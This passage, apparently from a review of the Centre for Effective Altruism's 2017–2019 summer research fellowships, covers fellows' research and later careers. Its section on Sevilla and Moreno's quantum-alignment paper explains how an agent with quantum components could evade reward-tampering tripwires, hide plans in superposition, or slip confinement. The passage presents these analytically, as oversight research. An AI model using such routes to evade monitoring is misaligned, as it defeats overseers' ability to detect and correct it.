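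They admitted that the last step was the weakest. A commenter disputed the first step, saying that six degrees of warming would probably take 150 years or more because the oceans absorb so much heat, and that people would probably have the technology to stop it by then. *Climate change and longtermism*, a later book-length report, is also more optimistic. It cites models in which four degrees of warming does damage equal to about 5% of global GDP, in a world that is still much richer than today's. This makes it harder to assume a collapse, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about six degrees of warming.

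Barry and Melchin asked readers to treat all their findings as invitations to further research, and they knew of no plans to develop the model. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, later began building its own software to compare the cost-effectiveness of different causes.

### Tench's case for strict norms

Emily Tench's essay, *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms*, is about the side effects of breaking a rule for a good cause. Tench starts with the example of a village's water supply. Each villager gains by dumping a little rubbish in it, but the water is ruined if everybody does, so the village punishes polluters. Tench argues that trust is also a common good, and that norms such as honesty protect it.

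Someone who breaks a norm therefore damages both the trust that everybody relies on and their own reputation. If they belong to a movement, they also damage its reputation, which is usually worth far more than one person's. Tench concluded that even consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, should normally keep to common-sense norms.

The essay's more controversial claim is that altruists should go further than common sense requires. Tench picked four norms that people undervalue because of their biases: be intellectually humble, discuss things collaboratively, be honest, and help others. On humility, the essay cites evidence that people who are 90% confident of something are right less than half the time. Tench chose the norms by reading online discussions, talking to other effective altruists and taking a poll, so the list partly reflects what the community already admired.

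In a detailed reply, one commenter argued that societies have been adjusting their norms for a very long time, and that those whose norms worked best have passed them on. If being exceptionally helpful were a good way to build a reputation, the commenter wrote, politicians and businesses would have discovered it by now. The commenter added that public humility also has a drawback, because audiences often dismiss a speaker who begins by admitting to not being an expert.

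The water supply suggests a partial answer. A member who cuts corners bears little of the damage to the movement, so norms that suit individuals may be too lax for the group. But political parties and companies also have reputations to protect, and this doesn't explain why they haven't adopted stricter norms.

The commenter's objection on honesty is harder to answer. Tench's main example was GiveWell, whose founders had once promoted it online without revealing who they were. The commenter pointed out that this was plain deception, which ordinary morality already forbids, so it can't show that people need to be more honest than ordinary morality requires. Tench's definition of honesty also rules out true statements meant to mislead, but the example was Bill Clinton's carefully worded denial of an affair, which many people with ordinary standards thought dishonest.

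Another commenter said that effective altruists on Facebook practised none of the four norms and had dismissed the commenter's ideas for lack of a doctorate. A moderator of the Facebook group replied with several sarcastic paragraphs about the commenter's work.

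## Research on AI and the long-term future, and the fellows' later careers

The best-documented research on AI from the fellowship is the quantum computing paper that Jaime Sevilla wrote in the summer of 2019 with Pablo Moreno, a doctoral student in quantum computing in Madrid. They asked whether people working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend) need to understand quantum computers. Their answer was mostly no. They labelled the work "exploratory" and warned that they might have overlooked something important.

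### What quantum computers would change

An ordinary computer's memory is always in one definite state, while a quantum computer's can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of many states. Measuring a superposition gives only one of those states and destroys the rest of the information. Sevilla and Moreno summarized what alignment researchers need to know about this in three rules of thumb.

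They called one of them quantum speedup. An ordinary computer can do anything a quantum computer can if given up to exponentially more time, and the difference is usually much smaller. Grover's algorithm can search a million unsorted items in roughly a thousand steps (the square root of a million), while an ordinary computer may have to check them all. For a few problems, such as factoring large numbers, the gain over the best known ordinary method is exponential.

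Quantum obfuscation means that nobody can efficiently read a quantum computer's state while it is running. An observer can repeat the computation many times and piece the state together from the results, but the number of repetitions grows with the number of possible states, which doubles with every extra quantum bit (qubit) and reaches about a billion at thirty qubits. Quantum isolation means that the computer can't interact with the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

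Sevilla and Moreno's main argument was that alignment research was stuck because researchers had not yet agreed on a precise statement of their whole problem. In their view, a field usually starts by stating its problem precisely, then solves it in theory, and only later makes the solution fast enough to use. Computer chess, for example, went from Claude Shannon's paper in 1950 to Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which quantum computing had helped anyone state a problem precisely. It had mostly given people faster ways to solve problems they had already defined.

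They therefore expected quantum computers to provide surplus computing power for known algorithms, but not new ideas about alignment. This surplus worried them a little because it could make brute-force methods practical, and AI systems built that way might be harder to understand.

They also distinguished two strategies for alignment. Incentive design means building an agent to have good goals from the start, and active oversight means watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. They argued that good incentives don't depend on the hardware, and that an agent isn't really safe if exponentially more computing power would make it unsafe. The three research agendas they reviewed were mostly about incentive design. Quantum computing was more of a problem for oversight, and they found four areas of oversight where it might matter.

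Tripwires are mechanisms that raise an alarm when an agent tries to tamper with its own reward. An agent with quantum components could evade a tripwire that inspects its internal state, because the overseer would see only the inputs and outputs of those components. An agent could also hide its plans with ordinary encryption, but that would look suspicious if it had no other reason to encrypt anything. Keeping information in a superposition has an innocent explanation, since the agent might just be trying to compute faster.

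Sevilla and Moreno suggested putting the tripwire inside the computation. An extra qubit would flag forbidden states and freeze them, and the overseer would then estimate whether the qubit had flagged any state in the superposition. But for this last step they proposed a technique they had earlier called inefficient, so it is unclear how practical such a tripwire would be.

Adversarial blinding and informed oversight both assume that the overseer has a quantum computer and the agent doesn't. In adversarial blinding, the overseer could make the reward depend on something that an ordinary computer can't efficiently calculate, so that the agent would struggle to work out how to cheat. In informed oversight, the overseer could quickly run safety checks that would take the agent exponentially long. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the argument about incentive design, because they fail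 if the agent gets hold of a quantum computer. Sevilla and Moreno admitted that it might be impossible to prevent this.

Even if acting on the world destroys part of a superposition, checking for this side effect is a poor way for an overseer to catch a quantum agent. Part of a state can look collapsed merely because every branch of the computation agrees on it, and checking causes a collapse anyway. A quantum computer also doesn't naturally confine an agent, which can get out by accepting the loss of some of its superposition.

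### How the argument has aged

Later research has mostly supported Sevilla and Moreno's caution about speed. They knew in 2019 that some exponential gains in machine learning came with caveats. According to *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), work by Ewin Tang and others has since reduced the quantum advantage from exponential to polynomial, which is far smaller, for a broad class of tasks, provided the ordinary computer has comparable access to the data. Showing a practical advantage for this family of methods will still require large, fast quantum computers that can tolerate their own errors.

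Other results support the possibility of exponential gains. The same review cites a recent proof of an exponential advantage in classifying ordinary data, which doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) describes an artificial learning problem on which a quantum computer does well. No efficient ordinary program can do much better than guessing on it, provided that a certain problem in number theory is as hard as mathematicians believe. It is an open question whether that advantage extends to real-world data. Exponential gains therefore look somewhat more plausible than they did in 2019, but Sevilla and Moreno had allowed for them.

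*The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (2026) is harder to fit into their scheme. Treating a quantum computer as just a faster machine is too simple, because some of the advantages the paper covers would remain even if quantum computers turned out to be no faster than ordinary ones. Another result is that training data from a quantum computer can make an ordinary model more powerful than ordinary computing alone would allow. Such a model would still run on ordinary hardware, where an overseer could read its internal state, so quantum obfuscation wouldn't be a problem.

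These points don't overturn the main conclusion that most alignment researchers don't need expertise in quantum computing. Companies run today's AI systems on ordinary chips, and the difficulty of inspecting a quantum agent remains hypothetical. But the conclusion was partly a judgement about the research agendas of 2019, and it is weaker for researchers who work mainly on oversight, because all the exceptions concern oversight.

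### Other research from 2018 and 2019

Sevilla also drafted a broader report on the subject, *Quantum Computing*, during the fellowship and kept working on it afterwards. He wrote it for donors who care about the long-term future, spent about 80 hours on it, and called its results educated guesses. He advised against funding technical research on quantum computing, or making a career of it, as a form of philanthropy. But he thought it was worth funding about 100 hours of research on when large quantum computers would arrive and whether governments could regulate them. He argued that these computers should be fairly easy to track because they seem to need extreme physical conditions.

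The report also covers cryptography, since a large quantum computer could break commonly used public-key encryption. Sevilla expected researchers to find secure replacements but thought getting people to adopt them in time would be harder. He guessed, very tentatively, that quantum computing would not greatly increase biological risks.

When Sevilla described his summer in September 2019, he had published four other pieces:

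- a summary of the quantum paper on the Effective Altruism Forum
- *Confounders Made Simple*, an article on the website Towards Data Science
- a summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian ethics
- *How to generate research proposals*, on how he found and chose his research questions

The quantum report was still a draft, and three other pieces of work were unpublished: an early model of the best time to intervene in a problem, a proposal for research on causal discovery (working out what causes what from data), and a list of about 80 research ideas. He had also looked into several subjects and dropped them, including the simulation hypothesis (the idea that our world is a computer simulation).

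Much less is known about what the other fellows of those two years produced, partly because some of the 2019 fellows wrote nothing. Max Daniel didn't say what his two projects in 2018 were about.

Sevilla also gave feedback on Vladimir Mikulik's work on mesa-optimizers (learned systems that themselves pursue objectives) and on Jah Ying Chung's "EA Development Framework". He didn't call Mikulik or Chung a fellow, and several organisations shared the office, so his feedback alone doesn't show that their work came out of the fellowship.

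### What some of the fellows did next

Sevilla became a research affiliate at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2019. The next year he started a doctorate at Aberdeen on explaining the reasoning of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. According to his online CV, he paused the doctorate in 2022, the year he co-founded Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. By then he had also co-founded an organisation that works on managing global risks in Spanish-speaking countries. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, gave Epoch $1.9 million in 2022 and $6.9 million in 2023.

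Sevilla is now chief executive of the institute, according to Epoch AI's profile *Jaime Sevilla*. In May 2026 he and Luke Emberson estimated that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the computing capacity to supply it. Computing power had also been central to his quantum paper. He had already worked on deep learning as a research intern in Madrid in 2018 and 2019, however, so this common theme does not by itself show that the fellowship led to his later career.

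Daniel was in the first group of FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which started in October 2018, and later helped to run it. By Daniel's own account, he also chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants, and was chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill for the book *What We Owe the Future*. In November 2022 he joined Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its profile *Max Daniel* lists his current job as senior program officer for "Short Timelines Special Projects".

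Denise Melchin, who built the Causal Networks Model with Alex Barry in 2017, described her career up to late 2020 in *My mistakes on the path to impact*. In 2018 she applied for about seven research and grantmaking jobs at EA organisations and reached the last stage four times, but received no job offer. A three-month trial at Open Philanthropy fell through because the organisation couldn't provide a visa. After some part-time work as a research assistant, she became a data analyst in the UK Civil Service in January 2020 and was promoted to a management role that November.

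Melchin thought she had relied too much on the EA community and built too few general skills. One of her examples was that she had interned only at EA organisations. She doesn't name them, but her second internship was in the summer of 2017. This makes it easier to understand why she warned under Sevilla's post that the fellowship might not help students' careers.

Danae Arroyos-Calvera, who wrote the 2017 article on DALYs, is an associate professor of economics. The University of Birmingham's profile *Dr Danae Arroyos-Calvera* describes experiments on how people value life and health, whose results governments can use when deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths and illness. This is close to the subject of her article, but since she chose to spend a summer on DALYs, she may well have been interested in the area already.

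The people Emily Tench thanked for comments on *The extraordinary value of ordinary norms* included the philosopher Christian Tarsney and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts about AI. Tench didn't describe either as a fellow, and their comments on the draft don't show that they were.

### How much of this the fellowship caused

These careers can't show how much difference the fellowship made. The organisers tried to pick people who would do well, and in 2019 they rejected most applicants. Some of the people they chose would probably have had impressive careers without the fellowship.

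Several fellows had also been involved in effective altruism for years. Melchin discovered it in 2012. Daniel had worked for an EA organisation in Berlin since mid-2016, and in 2017 he first spoke with Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later directed the Research Scholars Programme.

Daniel applied for his job at FHI before his summer as a CEA fellow began, so the fellowship can't have prompted him to apply, though it may have helped him to do the job. He was one of nine people who joined from about 150 applicants, according to figures in Hadshar's *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020). Because he started within months of the fellowship, a list of fellows' later careers could give the false impression that it led to the job.

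A list can also leave out real effects, such as the programme helping the 2019 fellow decide to turn down a job. Following the steps from the fellowship to a particular result is more informative. Sevilla began his work on the timing of interventions as a fellow, wrote a new career plan, and used it to apply for seven jobs and grants. One application won him a grant from the Effective Altruism Foundation to continue that work. He might have found something just as good after a different summer, but the fellowship's link to the grant is much clearer than its link to Epoch three years later. In their *Review of FHI's Summer Research Fellowship 2020*, Hadshar and Lorch mention similar cases in which two of the successor programme's fellows went straight on to paid work with their mentors.

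Measuring the fellowship's overall effect would require comparing the fellows with similar people who didn't take part, ideally applicants who reached the interview and narrowly missed a place. CEA doesn't appear to have published such a comparison for any of the three editions. Even a careful one would be hard to interpret, because with only 11 fellows in a year, the result could depend heavily on whether one of them founded an organisation like Epoch.
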